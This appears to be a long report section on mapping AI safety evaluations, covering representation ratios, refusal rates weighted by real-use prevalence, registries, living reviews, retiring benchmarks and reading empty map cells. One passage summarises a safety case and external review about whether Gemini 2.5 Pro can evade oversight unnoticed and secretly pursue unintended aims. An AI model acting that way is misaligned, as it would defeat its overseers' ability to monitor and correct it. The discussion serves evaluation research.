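A lack of tests for some harms doesn't prove measurability bias, because those harms might not matter much. Health researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a disease gets its fair share of research. They compare the number of trials or the funding with the burden of the disease, usually in disability-adjusted life years. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by its severity.

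For AI, the comparison could be a simple ratio:

representation = share of all evaluations ÷ share of total importance

A ratio of 2 means that a risk has twice as many evaluations as its importance would suggest, and 0.5 means half as many. AI has no equivalent of the disability-adjusted life year for measuring importance, but three substitutes are recorded incidents, experts' ratings and how often the problem comes up in real use. The table applies them to the invented map from the start, which had in total 12 evaluations for biological weapons, seven for cheating and four for emotional dependence. The importance shares are also invented.

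| Risk | Share of evaluations | Ratio by incidents | Ratio by expert rating | Ratio by frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 52% | 26 (share of incidents: 2%) | 0.9 (share of importance: 60%) | 52 (share of cases: 1%) |
| Cheating on assigned tasks | 30% | 0.8 (38%) | 1.2 (25%) | 0.4 (79%) |
| Emotional dependence | 17% | 0.3 (60%) | 1.2 (15%) | 0.9 (20%) |

The most neglected risk is emotional dependence when judged by incidents, biological weapons when judged by expert ratings, and cheating when judged by frequency. A funder could justify prioritizing any of the three by choosing the measure that favors it, so a mapping team should choose its measures in the protocol and publish the results for all of them.

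Each basis for comparison has its own bias. Incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so they favour harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on AI. They tend to miss gradual harms, such as someone slowly ceasing to see friends. They also contain no incidents for catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and low numbers could also mean that existing tests and safeguards are working.

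Expert ratings can cover future harms, but the experts are often the same people who write the tests. If biosecurity researchers rate biological weapons as the greatest danger and also build most of the tests, the ratings will match the tests, but this won't show that either is right. Ratings by people who don't build evaluations would be a better comparison, though those raters would know less about the technology.

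The frequency of each harm in real use reflects actual behaviour, but it doesn't account for severity. Companies also hold most of the records, and the public collections contain conversations from people who agreed to share them.

Even a reliable yardstick would show only that a risk is under-tested, not why. To test for measurability bias, a team also needs people who haven't seen the evaluation counts to rate how hard each risk is to test, for example by estimating the cost of a convincing study. The team could then check whether risks that are easier to test have more evaluations than harder ones of similar importance. With the 24 subdomains from Slattery and colleagues, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the team could detect only a fairly strong bias.

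Nobody appears to have run this test on AI safety evaluations, so the size of any measurability bias is unknown. The bias is likely, though, given signs such as the interviewee's comment about sensitive content and Yu and colleagues' finding that four-fifths of safety benchmarks test dangers that people already understand.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues suggest a way to connect test results with real use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind:

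estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and chatbots. The table shows the paper's figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, with the results converted to answers per 100,000 requests of any kind.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
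|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The model's refusal rates for sexual content and violence are only about four percentage points apart, but it would answer almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones because people make so many more of them.

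These values come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text appears to swap the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. As a result, it estimates that violent requests the model answers make up 1.15 per cent of all requests, which is impossible because only 0.79 per cent of requests are about violence. A funder relying on the main table would worry about the wrong category. Systematic reviewers try to catch such errors through double data extraction, in which two people copy the figures separately and compare them.

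The calculation assumes that a model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be more blatant than what people type. It also treats all harmful answers as equally bad. Self-harm comes last in the table, but it would tie with sexual content if one harmful answer about self-harm were as bad as about 1,000 sexual ones. Many people would accept that ratio, since much of the sexual content is probably fiction that harms nobody. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problems with WildChat and present the figures as an illustration, not a precise estimate of risk.

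A newer study of how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe mental-health problems also accounts for severity and the number of users. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time, but the estimated burden of harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large. Most of the difference comes from their estimated shares of use, which were 59 per cent for ChatGPT and 3 per cent for Claude. The burden estimate helps a regulator decide which company to contact first, but it doesn't show that one model is safer than the other.

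### When concentration makes sense

An uneven map can result from good decisions. If sexual requests make up 6 per cent of what people ask, developers can reasonably have many tests of how models handle them. Many tests for biological weapons may also be justified despite few or no recorded incidents, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. And a crowded cell may contain several old tests whose answers have leaked and only one that still works.

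The difficulty of measuring a harm can also be a good reason not to test for it. A funder who can afford only one study might have to choose between a sound test of a moderate harm and an unreliable test of a serious one. The sound test could be the better choice, particularly if false reassurance about the serious harm would lead a company to relax its safeguards. The funder could instead pay for research on how to measure the serious harm, though that research wouldn't add anything to the map for years.

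Some harms can be studied without testing a model. Labour inspections or company accounts can show what moderators are paid, and economists can study job losses with employment data. Rows for these subjects will look neglected on a map of model tests even if there is good evidence elsewhere. The map should link to that evidence or leave the rows out.

These are good arguments for particular priorities, but they don't show that anyone arrived at the present distribution by weighing importance against cost. The interviewees mostly described commercial pressure, reputation and regulation. People can defend almost any distribution afterwards by choosing a criterion that fits it, so the defence is more convincing when a funder or company published its priorities before commissioning the tests.

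### Whether a registry would help

A registry of AI evaluations would work like one for clinical trials. Before testing, an evaluator would record the model, the test, the scoring method and a date for publishing the results. Outsiders could then see which results never appeared and which scoring methods changed.

The catalogue by Reuel, Chim and colleagues is the nearest thing at present, with more than 100,000 results from 30 organisations. It gathers results after publication, so it can't include tests that companies kept private. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind it, leaves a cell empty rather than estimating a score that a developer hasn't published.

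The catalogue has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some plans may exist that nobody has added. Still, *Safety Under Scaffolding* similarly describes registering plans in advance as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

Registration became normal in medicine after leading journals made it a condition of publication in 2005. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI conferences and journals do the same, though it notes that researchers in other fields find that registration adds stress and lengthens projects. This would work for academics but have little effect on companies, which publish system cards on their own websites without an editor's approval. A regulator or a large customer would have to impose the requirement on them.

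Companies could fairly object to publishing every plan, because a description of a weapons test could help an attacker, and developers run some tests hundreds of times while they build a model. A workable rule would cover only the tests that inform a decision to release a model, and would let companies deposit sensitive plans in confidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, already allows for confidential deposits. At a minimum, developers must state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

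Cheating on preregistration would be easier in AI than in medicine. An AI company can run a benchmark overnight, see the result, register the test the next morning and run it again. A drug company can't secretly do the same with a large trial, because it would have to recruit all the patients again. An outside evaluator could prevent this cheating by keeping the questions private until the AI company has registered its plan and handed over a fixed version of the model.

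A registry would do less about measurability bias, since nobody registers a test they don't intend to run. It might make the bias worse, because a fixed question set is easier to describe in advance than open-ended red teaming. Regulators could reduce the bias by giving companies a standard list of hazards and requiring an entry for each one. A company that hadn't run a test would have to state whether it had no method, lacked the data, or had decided the hazard wasn't a priority. Funders could then pay for research where several companies report having no method, and regulators could question a company that claims a test is impossible when its competitors have published one.

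## How can the map be kept up to date?

A map of AI tests starts to go out of date on the day the search for tests ends. New tests appear, and old ones stop working, for example because models have learned the answers. Medical researchers add new evidence through living systematic reviews, in which they keep searching for studies after publication. They have less experience with evidence that stops being useful, because a sound drug trial from 2015 is usually still sound today.

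### When to keep a review living

Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews* defines a living review as one whose authors search about once a month and add any important new evidence immediately. Most reviews don't need this. Cochrane's handbook cites a study of 100 reviews in which the median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed an update, although 23 per cent were out of date within two years and 7 per cent were already out of date at publication. Cochrane originally meant to update every review whenever new evidence appeared, but according to *When and how to update systematic reviews*, it had to settle for updates every two years, and later for updates based on need and priority.

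A living review makes most sense when the question is a priority, the evidence is uncertain, and more studies are known to be coming. A map of AI tests meets all three conditions, since companies release new models every few months and researchers keep publishing new tests. In medicine, finding the staff to keep a living review going has been harder than meeting these conditions.

Teams usually combine a fixed schedule with triggers for extra updates. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 protocol, schedules a search every six months, or sooner if a regulator approves a drug or a pivotal trial comes out. For an AI map, the triggers could be a major new system card, a serious incident or a law that names a new hazard.

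Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) set out the reporting standard for living reviews in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. They ask authors to number each version, explain what prompted it, list the studies added or removed, and say whether any change of method also applies to the older studies. With such a list, readers of SafetyPrompts would have known why its count for 2023 fell between versions.

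Authors should also state when they plan to stop updating the map, or say that they have no plan. *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review* (Schunemann 2023) gives one reason to stop, which is that the evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that matter to decision-makers. A map of AI tests may never reach that point, because each new model raises the same questions again. Updates are more likely to stop because the money runs out or the team takes up other work.

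### How long living reviews last

The best evidence on whether living reviews keep being updated comes from the pandemic, when they became popular. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues counted 97 on COVID-19 alone by November 2022 (*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, 2023).

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports how often Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19 had been updated by June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four more than once. Updates were promised every four to six months for six of the reviews, but only one of those six was updated on schedule.

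De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 of the reviews with a separate list of COVID-19 trials. The reviews had dealt with 118 relevant trials and missed another 119. Of the missing trials, 69 came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49 came out after the authors submitted a version but before Cochrane published it. A team that publishes its own map online doesn't have to wait for a journal, so it could avoid missing most of the second group.

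Six authors explained in interviews why the updates stopped. They mentioned editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the burden of screening. Some thought their conclusions still held but couldn't tell readers so in the Cochrane Library.

These results look worse than they are. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* found that 63 per cent of Cochrane's ordinary reviews of treatments had never been updated either, and most of those had been out for much longer than the COVID-19 reviews. Calling a review living may well have made an update more likely. But it also leads readers to expect a current review, when they would know that an ordinary one may be old.

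*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) surveyed living reviews across medicine. Of the 19 that had an update schedule and had been updated at least once, eight had then gone more than three times their planned interval without another update. None of the reviews surveyed carried a notice that it had been retired.

Some teams do keep their reviews up to date. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe a Cochrane review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026), in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, cite a much larger review of COVID-19 treatments by the Pan American Health Organization, which grew from 44 studies in April 2020 to 924 trials of 305 treatments after 48 updates.

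The workload varies widely. In pilot projects that Natarajan and colleagues cite, teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours.

### Living maps

A map should be easier to maintain than a review because nobody has to recalculate a combined result. Campbell, Wong and colleagues make this point in their plan for a survey of gap maps, and add that an online map is easy to change. Reviewers who repeat an analysis every time a trial appears are also more likely to find a significant effect by chance. Adding a study to a map avoids this risk because it involves no significance test.

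Few map-makers seem to have taken advantage of this. Saran and White considered maps less useful for setting research priorities after two to three years. Of the organisations they compared in 2018, two regularly updated their collections, while others had a policy of updating but no mechanism for it. Sightsavers, a charity that works on eye health, updates its gap maps every three to four years, and a full update can take 6 to 10 months, according to *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes*.

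The EPPI-Centre made a living map of COVID-19 research, and *Surgical systematic reviews* describes a continuously updated map of research on pancreatic surgery. Neither has an update record as well documented as the Pan American Health Organization's. Campbell, Wong and colleagues found little guidance on how to make a living map, so an AI team would have to take most of its rules from living reviews.

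### How AI tests lose their value

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to stop using a benchmark. They include contamination and a poorly balanced mix of questions, which may let a model score well without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Another reason is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Annotation errors are also a problem, including in virology, the subject that someone interested in biological weapons would look at first. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a check of MMLU that found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions examined, compared with 6.5 per cent for MMLU as a whole.

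The other three reasons come from changes in the world. The task may stop mattering, words may change their meaning, or people may start using AI in ways the test doesn't resemble. For example, in one popular test, the model must find a single fact hidden in a long document, but many real applications require a model to find several facts and reason about them. Similarly, most of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' sample consist of a single exchange, while more and more systems work through long tasks with tools.

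A team that adds new tests but never checks the old ones will end up with a misleading map. If researchers publish 50 tests a year and each works for three years, after ten years the map will have 500 tests, of which about 150 still work. Its cells will look fuller every year, even though the number of working tests stopped growing after the third.

Saturation also means something different for safety tests than for tests of general ability. If every major model refuses every request on a list, the list no longer helps to rank them, but it would still identify a new model that answered half. When every model gets top marks on a test of dangerous knowledge, nobody expects the next one to score low, so the test can no longer provide reassurance. It still shows that the models have the knowledge. A map that dropped both tests as saturated would lose useful evidence.

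### Stale repositories

Solanke reports that 137 of the 195 benchmarks in AISafetyBenchExplorer have stale GitHub repositories and 96 have stale Hugging Face datasets. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define "stale". The counts would be very different if it meant untouched for six months rather than three years.

The age of the benchmarks could explain much of this staleness. Solanke's yearly figures imply about 118 new benchmarks from 2022 to 2024, all of them more than a year old when the catalogue came out in early 2026. If "stale" means no change for a year, 137 is roughly the count we would expect when researchers publish a benchmark and then start something else.

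Leaving a benchmark unchanged can be reasonable, because its questions have to stay the same for scores from different years to be comparable. Frequent edits can also make a benchmark harder to use. Neglect is a problem when the code no longer runs, the download link is dead or the makers ignore reports of wrong answers. A coder can check for all three in an afternoon, and the results are more useful to users than the date of the last change.

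Some benchmarks look abandoned. *Abandoned?*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, followed up three Chinese safety benchmarks and found little upkeep since their launch. One was SuperCLUE-Safety, released in September 2023. Its makers kept posting updates to their other benchmarks every week or so, but posted nothing on their website about this one. They evidently had the staff to maintain it but chose to work on other things.

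### Upkeep of the AI catalogues

The catalogues of AI tests and risks, like living reviews, are hard to keep up to date. Röttger and colleagues plan to update SafetyPrompts continuously, but it gained only five datasets between December 2024 and April 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have gained about 20. Late indexing may explain the shortfall, but a user in April 2025 would have been wrong to treat the list as current.

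BetterBench describes itself as a living database and promises updates "over time" but sets no schedule, so users can't tell whether an update is late. The AI Risk Repository by Slattery and colleagues has the clearest record of growth, but it lists risks rather than tests, so someone would still have to find the tests.

An AI map should display the date of its last complete search, the date of the next one, and who is paying for the work and until when. If the next date passes without a search, readers can see that the map is overdue for an update, even if nobody is left on the team to post a notice.

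### A catalogue that rebuilds itself every day

Evaluation Cards, the catalogue that Reuel, Chim and colleagues released in June 2026, replaces the periodic search with an automatic feed. Every morning a program collects test results from the shared repository Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions drafted by a language model, and basic facts about AI models. It splits each record into individual results, matches different spellings of the same name, attaches the descriptions and rebuilds the website. This takes less than 20 minutes.

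By June the catalogue covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5 per cent did not record the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), the maximum length of an answer, or both. Both of these basic settings are needed to repeat a test. Tests of agents need further details, such as limits on the run, and none of the records had them.

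For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings and outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of them. Some missing settings may be in the original papers but not in the leaderboards the catalogue draws on, so these figures are more reliable as a description of the records than of the tests.

The audit also found that the median benchmark had only three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7 per cent), but this mainly shows that the catalogue is unfinished. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the machine-drafted descriptions, which supply most of the fields. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description were 93 per cent complete on average and the others 11 per cent.

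Few pairings have results from more than one party, and those results often disagree. Where several organisations reported comparable scores, the scores in 94 of 181 sets differed by more than 5 per cent of the scale. In one case, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 20.9 per cent on a general-knowledge test, and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8 per cent. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the catalogue may have filed scores for two different models under one name.

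The project has better arrangements for upkeep than most living reviews. Volunteers run it, and the EvalEval Coalition behind it is hosted by the company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The volunteers have committed to a new release at least every six months. If fewer than two active maintainers remain, they will post a notice and make only security fixes and corrections until others join.

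Evaluation Cards still can't replace a gap map. Nobody searches for evaluations according to a protocol, so the catalogue misses any result that nobody contributed and that isn't on a page the program reads. It sorts benchmarks into 18 subjects, only one of which is "safety", with no separate rows for weapons, fraud or emotional dependence. It records how complete a test's documentation is but doesn't assess the test's quality. It is also built around benchmark scores, which leaves little room for trials with human participants.

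The feed can also misrepresent who does the testing. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety results come solely from developers, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that companies ran most of the evaluations in their system cards. The difference probably arises because the catalogue draws heavily on public leaderboards, while companies do much of their safety testing with private tests.

A map-making team could get a daily list of new benchmarks from the catalogue for almost nothing, but it would still need its own searches. When three groups looked for trials of long COVID treatments, all three search strategies found only about a quarter of the trials, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Updates that repeat only the cheapest search would gradually make the map less complete.

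### Screening with a language model

Screening is the obvious job to automate. The most important measure of a screening program is recall, the share of eligible records that it keeps. A program with 96 per cent recall discards four of every 100 eligible records before anyone reads them.

Natarajan and colleagues cite a synthesis of 24 studies of AI tools that found mean recall of 96 per cent. In another study, GPT-4o kept every record that people included after reading the full text, and would have reduced the screening work by 65 to 85 per cent. It kept as few as 58 per cent of the records that people had accepted from titles and abstracts alone. People accept many doubtful records at that stage and reject them later, so these omissions matter less.

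Models are less dependable at extracting data, which is the equivalent of coding in a map. In a study of GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the two models gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of those shared answers were correct. So in about 5 per cent of all cases, both gave the same wrong answer, and a team that checked only the disagreements would miss these mistakes.

Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, so they may well do better. But the studies were about medical research, which has standard terms and structured abstracts that papers on AI tests lack. For AI tests, the right answer also often depends on a rule in the map's protocol. Natarajan and colleagues chose their studies by judgement, not by a systematic search, so the results may not be typical. The Sightsavers protocol describes a more relevant experiment, which will use automation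 to update a gap map on cataracts.

Under the PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist, which Akl and colleagues reproduce, reviewers must give details of any automation tools they use to select studies, collect data or assess bias. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the output of language models, because the models can invent details and can give different answers when the prompt changes.

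### A month's work

This example compares three ways of screening. Suppose a monthly search for AI evaluations finds 1,000 new records, of which 20 are eligible. A person needs half a minute per record and recognises 90 per cent of the eligible ones. A language model recognises 96 per cent of them and discards 750 records in total. All mistakes are independent. Two people then code each eligible evaluation, which takes each person an hour, or about 40 hours in total.

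| Method | Screening hours per month | Hours including coding | Evaluations missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people screen everything and keep what either accepts | 17 | 57 | 2 |
| The model discards 750 records, and two people screen the rest | 4 | 44 | 12 |
| One person screens everything, and a second checks any rejected records that the model would keep | 10 | 50 | 3 |

Letting the model discard records saves the most time, but the team misses about ten more evaluations a year. Using the model to check one person's decisions saves about half as much time, and the team misses hardly any more evaluations than it would with two people screening. This second method is probably the better choice for most teams. Neither method reduces the total time much, because coding takes up most of it.

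The 12 missed evaluations may not be spread evenly over the map, and they would matter more if they were clustered. For example, a model with instructions written in January could miss every test of a kind of harm that researchers first describe in June. The map would then have an empty row for that harm, even though tests of it existed.

The team can check whether the model misses eligible evaluations by running it on ones already in the map. If it keeps all of 300 known evaluations, its recall on tests of that kind is probably at least 99 per cent. Checking a sample of the discarded records is less informative. The 750 discarded records contain on average 0.8 eligible ones, so a person who reads 100 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. The team should repeat the check on known evaluations whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and add a few recent evaluations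 found by other means.

### Retiring a test without deleting it

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal procedure for retiring benchmarks. Whoever retires a benchmark publishes a report with the reasons, the affected version, possible replacements and advice on interpreting past results. Retirement can be partial, so MMLU could lose its virology section and keep the rest. Government bodies and other outsiders can also retire a benchmark, which is necessary when its makers have abandoned it. The makers can appeal an outsider's decision.

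The proposal deliberately sets no thresholds. A map needs some, because otherwise two coders will retire different tests. The ones below are illustrative.

| Status | When to apply it | What the test is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | The last five major models all score within two points of the maximum | Catching a new model that does worse |
| Leaked | A model has trained on the answers, or does much better on these questions than on new ones like them | Scores of models that came out before the leak |
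| Faulty | Experts find errors in over 5 per cent of a sample | Any sections without the errors |
| Outgrown | The format no longer resembles how people use AI | Comparing older models |
| Unusable | The code or data is unavailable, and the makers don't reply within 60 days | A possible repair |
| Replaced | The makers release a new version | Interpreting scores on the old one |

Two people should check every test against these rules once a year, and sooner if somebody reports a problem. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or replaced, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. The field depends on developers volunteering the information, and so far none has, so a map-making team would have to do the checking itself.

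A retired test should stay in its cell, shown as an outline, with the date it was retired, the reason and a link to an archived copy. If five of nine question sets on biological weapons had leaked, the cell would show "4 of 9". A funder could see that researchers have worked on the subject and that most of their tests need new questions. A regulator reading an old system card could look up whether a test was still sound when the company used it. Archived tests that could help an attacker should be available only on request.

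San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI developers have little reason to retire benchmarks on which their models do well. Developers also have a reason to call a test outdated when their models do badly on it. The team should therefore publish every request to retire or restore a test, along with the name of the organisation that made it and its models' scores on that test.

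## What can a decision-maker conclude from an empty cell?

If a map still shows retired tests, readers can tell a cell whose tests have all been retired from one that never had any. When a cell never had any, a funder or regulator still needs to know why, because the right response could be to pay for a test, ask a company for a document or ignore the cell.

### Why a cell might be empty

| Reason | Evidence for it | Response |
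|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run a test | Repeated searches find nothing, and neither specialists nor developers know of one | Pay for a first test |
| The test is private | A system card mentions it without results, or an outside evaluator confirms it | Ask for the results, in confidence if necessary |
| The search missed it | A specialist names it, or a second search finds it | Add it, and search similar sources again |
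| The map's rules exclude it | It is on the list of rejected records | Read it before paying for another |
| The category doesn't apply | Nobody can describe a test that would belong there | Shade the cell and leave it out of the count of gaps |
| No valid test is possible yet | Specialists can't describe a study that would convince them | Pay for research on measurement, and rely on other safeguards |

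It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. In the invented map introduced earlier, the empty cell was for trials with human participants on emotional dependence. A funder could read the list of rejected studies in an hour and email a few psychologists who study chatbots, which would cost almost nothing compared with a year-long trial. People also tend to underestimate how much research exists. *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) reports that the team behind the Youth Endowment Fund's map expected 400 to 600 studies and found more than 2,000.

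A map's inclusion rules can easily leave a cell empty even though evidence exists. *3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an absolute gap, where few or no studies exist, from a synthesis gap, where there are many studies but no good recent review. If a map contains only reviews, an empty cell could be either. *Testing Usability of the Eye Health Evidence Gap Map* reports that when Sightsavers asked people to find gaps on its map of cataract research, six pointed out that randomised trials might fill some of them. The map had deliberately left out individual trials. A map of AI tests that accepts only benchmarks would likewise have empty cells wherever the evidence comes from red teaming.

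An empty cell is decent evidence that a subject has few tests but poor evidence that it has none, because searches often miss tests. In the earlier example, two searches together found 160 of an estimated 240 tests, so each test had a one in three chance of being missed. If the misses are independent, a cell with one test will look empty 33 per cent of the time, a cell with two tests 11 per cent, and a cell with three tests 4 per cent.

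Private tests are probably most common for the gravest dangers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that developers disclose least about the safety claims with the most serious consequences. A regulator can find out whether a test exists without its full publication. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers with restricted evidence state that it exists, explain what it is for and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

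Some cells will always be empty. If a map had four test methods as columns and took its rows from Slattery and colleagues' list, the rows for weak regulation and competition between developers would add eight "gaps" that no funder could fill.

It is harder to tell whether a cell is empty because nobody has tried to test something or because nobody knows how. A funder can ask specialists to describe a convincing study and estimate its cost. If they can, the obstacle is a lack of money or interest. If they can't agree on what would count as convincing, a new test may produce a number that means very little. One example is testing whether a model lacks an ability. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) notes that evaluators have no way to set an upper limit on what a model can do.

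Companies often have to decide before anyone fills the gap. In the Campbell manual, White and colleagues say that an agency running a programme without evidence should either switch to one that has evidence or collect evidence while the programme runs. They add that the agency can't call such a programme evidence-based. An AI company could likewise hold back a feature, or release it to a small group and measure the effects. Measuring the effects after release is reasonable for emotional dependence, but not for biological weapons, because the first bad result could be a catastrophe.

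### When a full cell is reassuring

Suppose a model passes all nine question sets on biological weapons. The size of the bubble on the map doesn't show how reassuring this is, because that depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass and how much the sets overlap. If a safe model passes each test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 50 per cent, one pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Nine independent passes multiply them by 1.8⁹, or about 198, so someone who started at even odds would end up 99.5 per cent confident that the model is safe. If the nine sets mostly share the same questions, nine passes multiply the odds by little more than 1.8, and confidence reaches only about 64 per cent. If a dangerous model passes as often as a safe one, nine passes don't change the odds.

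Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning to review a real set of tests. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The evidence came from tests of stealth (the ability to get round oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances).

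The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked them in real use. The stealth tests were also less independent than their number suggested. The reviewers chose not to report numerical odds because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. A team making a gap map should be just as wary of turning a full cell into a percentage.

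Apollo Research reported in 2024 that people in governments, companies and universities thought existing tests could only spot-check a danger. The report rests on informal conversations, and Apollo builds and runs such tests, so it benefits if people spend more on them, but the report gives a good example. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, was a common stand-in for a model's ability to work alone. Many of the problems were unclear or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a corrected version. Before that correction, an evidence gap map would have shown SWE-bench as a large and apparently sound test.

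### How well map-makers do in other fields

Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, examined 145 maps published by mid-2021, two-thirds of them in health. Only 62 reported a protocol. Fourteen had a plan for updates, which was often only an aspiration or dependent on funding.

About half of the maps weren't designed to find gaps. Only 49 mentioned gaps when describing their methods. Most of those just asserted that mapping the evidence would reveal gaps, and eight gave more detail. For one of the eight, researchers surveyed different groups of people about where they thought the evidence was sufficient. Fredlund and colleagues recommend a separate "gap analysis" after the map is finished. For AI, this could mean working through the six explanations above for each important empty cell.

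Some of the review's figures are inconsistent. The share of maps that involved stakeholders (the people a map is meant to serve) is 47.7 per cent in the abstract but 51.7 per cent in the main text. Several other percentages seem to be based on 149 maps instead of 145. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings much.

Readers find gaps easily but have more trouble with the rest of a map. In the cataract study, Sightsavers recruited ten clinicians, researchers and managers, and nine finished the tasks. All of them could identify gaps, but they struggled to find a study with both strong conclusions and sound methods. One person thought a red bubble meant a weak finding when it marked low confidence in a review's methods. Someone reading an AI map could similarly think a red bubble marks a dangerous model when it marks a poor test. The study was small and run by the people who made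 the map, but other users would probably have the same problems.

### Whether maps change what gets funded

Several funders have used evidence gap maps. The nearest precedent for a map of AI tests is the map of tools for studying farming and nutrition. According to White, a research programme called IMMANA required applicants to justify their proposed studies by referring to it. Porticus, a foundation, compared its child-protection grants with a map and found that some were in areas with little evidence. It later commissioned an evaluation in Africa of a programme that researchers had studied only in the United States. Only 21 of the 264 studies in the homelessness map were reviews, and the map's commissioner paid for three more.

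Similarly, 3ie funded 14 studies on how to get farmers to buy crop insurance after one of its maps showed little research on the subject, according to Snilstveit and colleagues.

These accounts come from people who make maps, and nobody knows what the funders would have done without a map. White says all the commissioners in the case studies had planned how to use their map before they ordered it, so they may have been unusually keen to follow the evidence anyway. 3ie has counted how often people used its work between 2013 and early 2020, but it counted the maps together with its evaluations and reviews.

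3ie's map of peacebuilding research, first published in 2015, is a less flattering case because it clearly didn't lead to an even spread of research. 3ie's *Building peaceful societies* (2020) describes an update that added 158 studies, some of them only because the map had become broader. Five years after the first map, 12 of the 40 types of programme still had no impact evaluation, while almost a third of all the evaluations concerned mental health and psychosocial support. Some gaps are understandable, since evaluations take years and some programmes, such as peacekeeping missions, must be very hard to evaluate.

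There is therefore little evidence that maps change research. Fredlund and colleagues found little research on how useful maps are for decisions, and *Working with policy makers to maximise the utility of EGMs* (Shaw, Briscoe and colleagues, 2023) also calls for a better understanding of how maps inform policy. A stronger study would compare how quickly researchers filled gaps that a map had highlighted with how quickly they filled similar gaps in a field without a map.

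### Three objections to mapping AI tests

A reader of the online mock-up objected that AI safety may not be settled enough for people to agree on its outcomes. Peacebuilding has the same problem. 3ie says that researchers there have no common set of outcomes, and that this limits how far anyone can compare or combine their studies. 3ie still sorted 276 studies by 40 types of programme and 18 outcomes. Disagreement about outcomes is a good reason not to average results, but a map of tests doesn't need to average them. The same reader thought a map could be useful for finding out whether anyone had done something yet, which would be the main use of a map of tests.

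A map takes 6 to 12 months to make, which is too slow for a decision about a particular model, such as how a regulator should respond to a release next month. A funder can often wait that long, because a good set of tests can itself take a small team several months to build. White and colleagues also suggest publishing in stages, starting with whatever is easiest to find. An AI team could publish a first version within weeks, using the tests from SafetyPrompts and recent system cards, as long as it labelled the empty cells "not yet searched".

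The work needed to make a map is a related worry. Campbell estimates that a map takes three or four people 6 to 12 months, which is 18 to 48 person-months if everyone works full-time. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months, spread over six people, to review one safety case. A map therefore takes about as much work as 5 to 12 such reviews, and is worth making only if many people use it.

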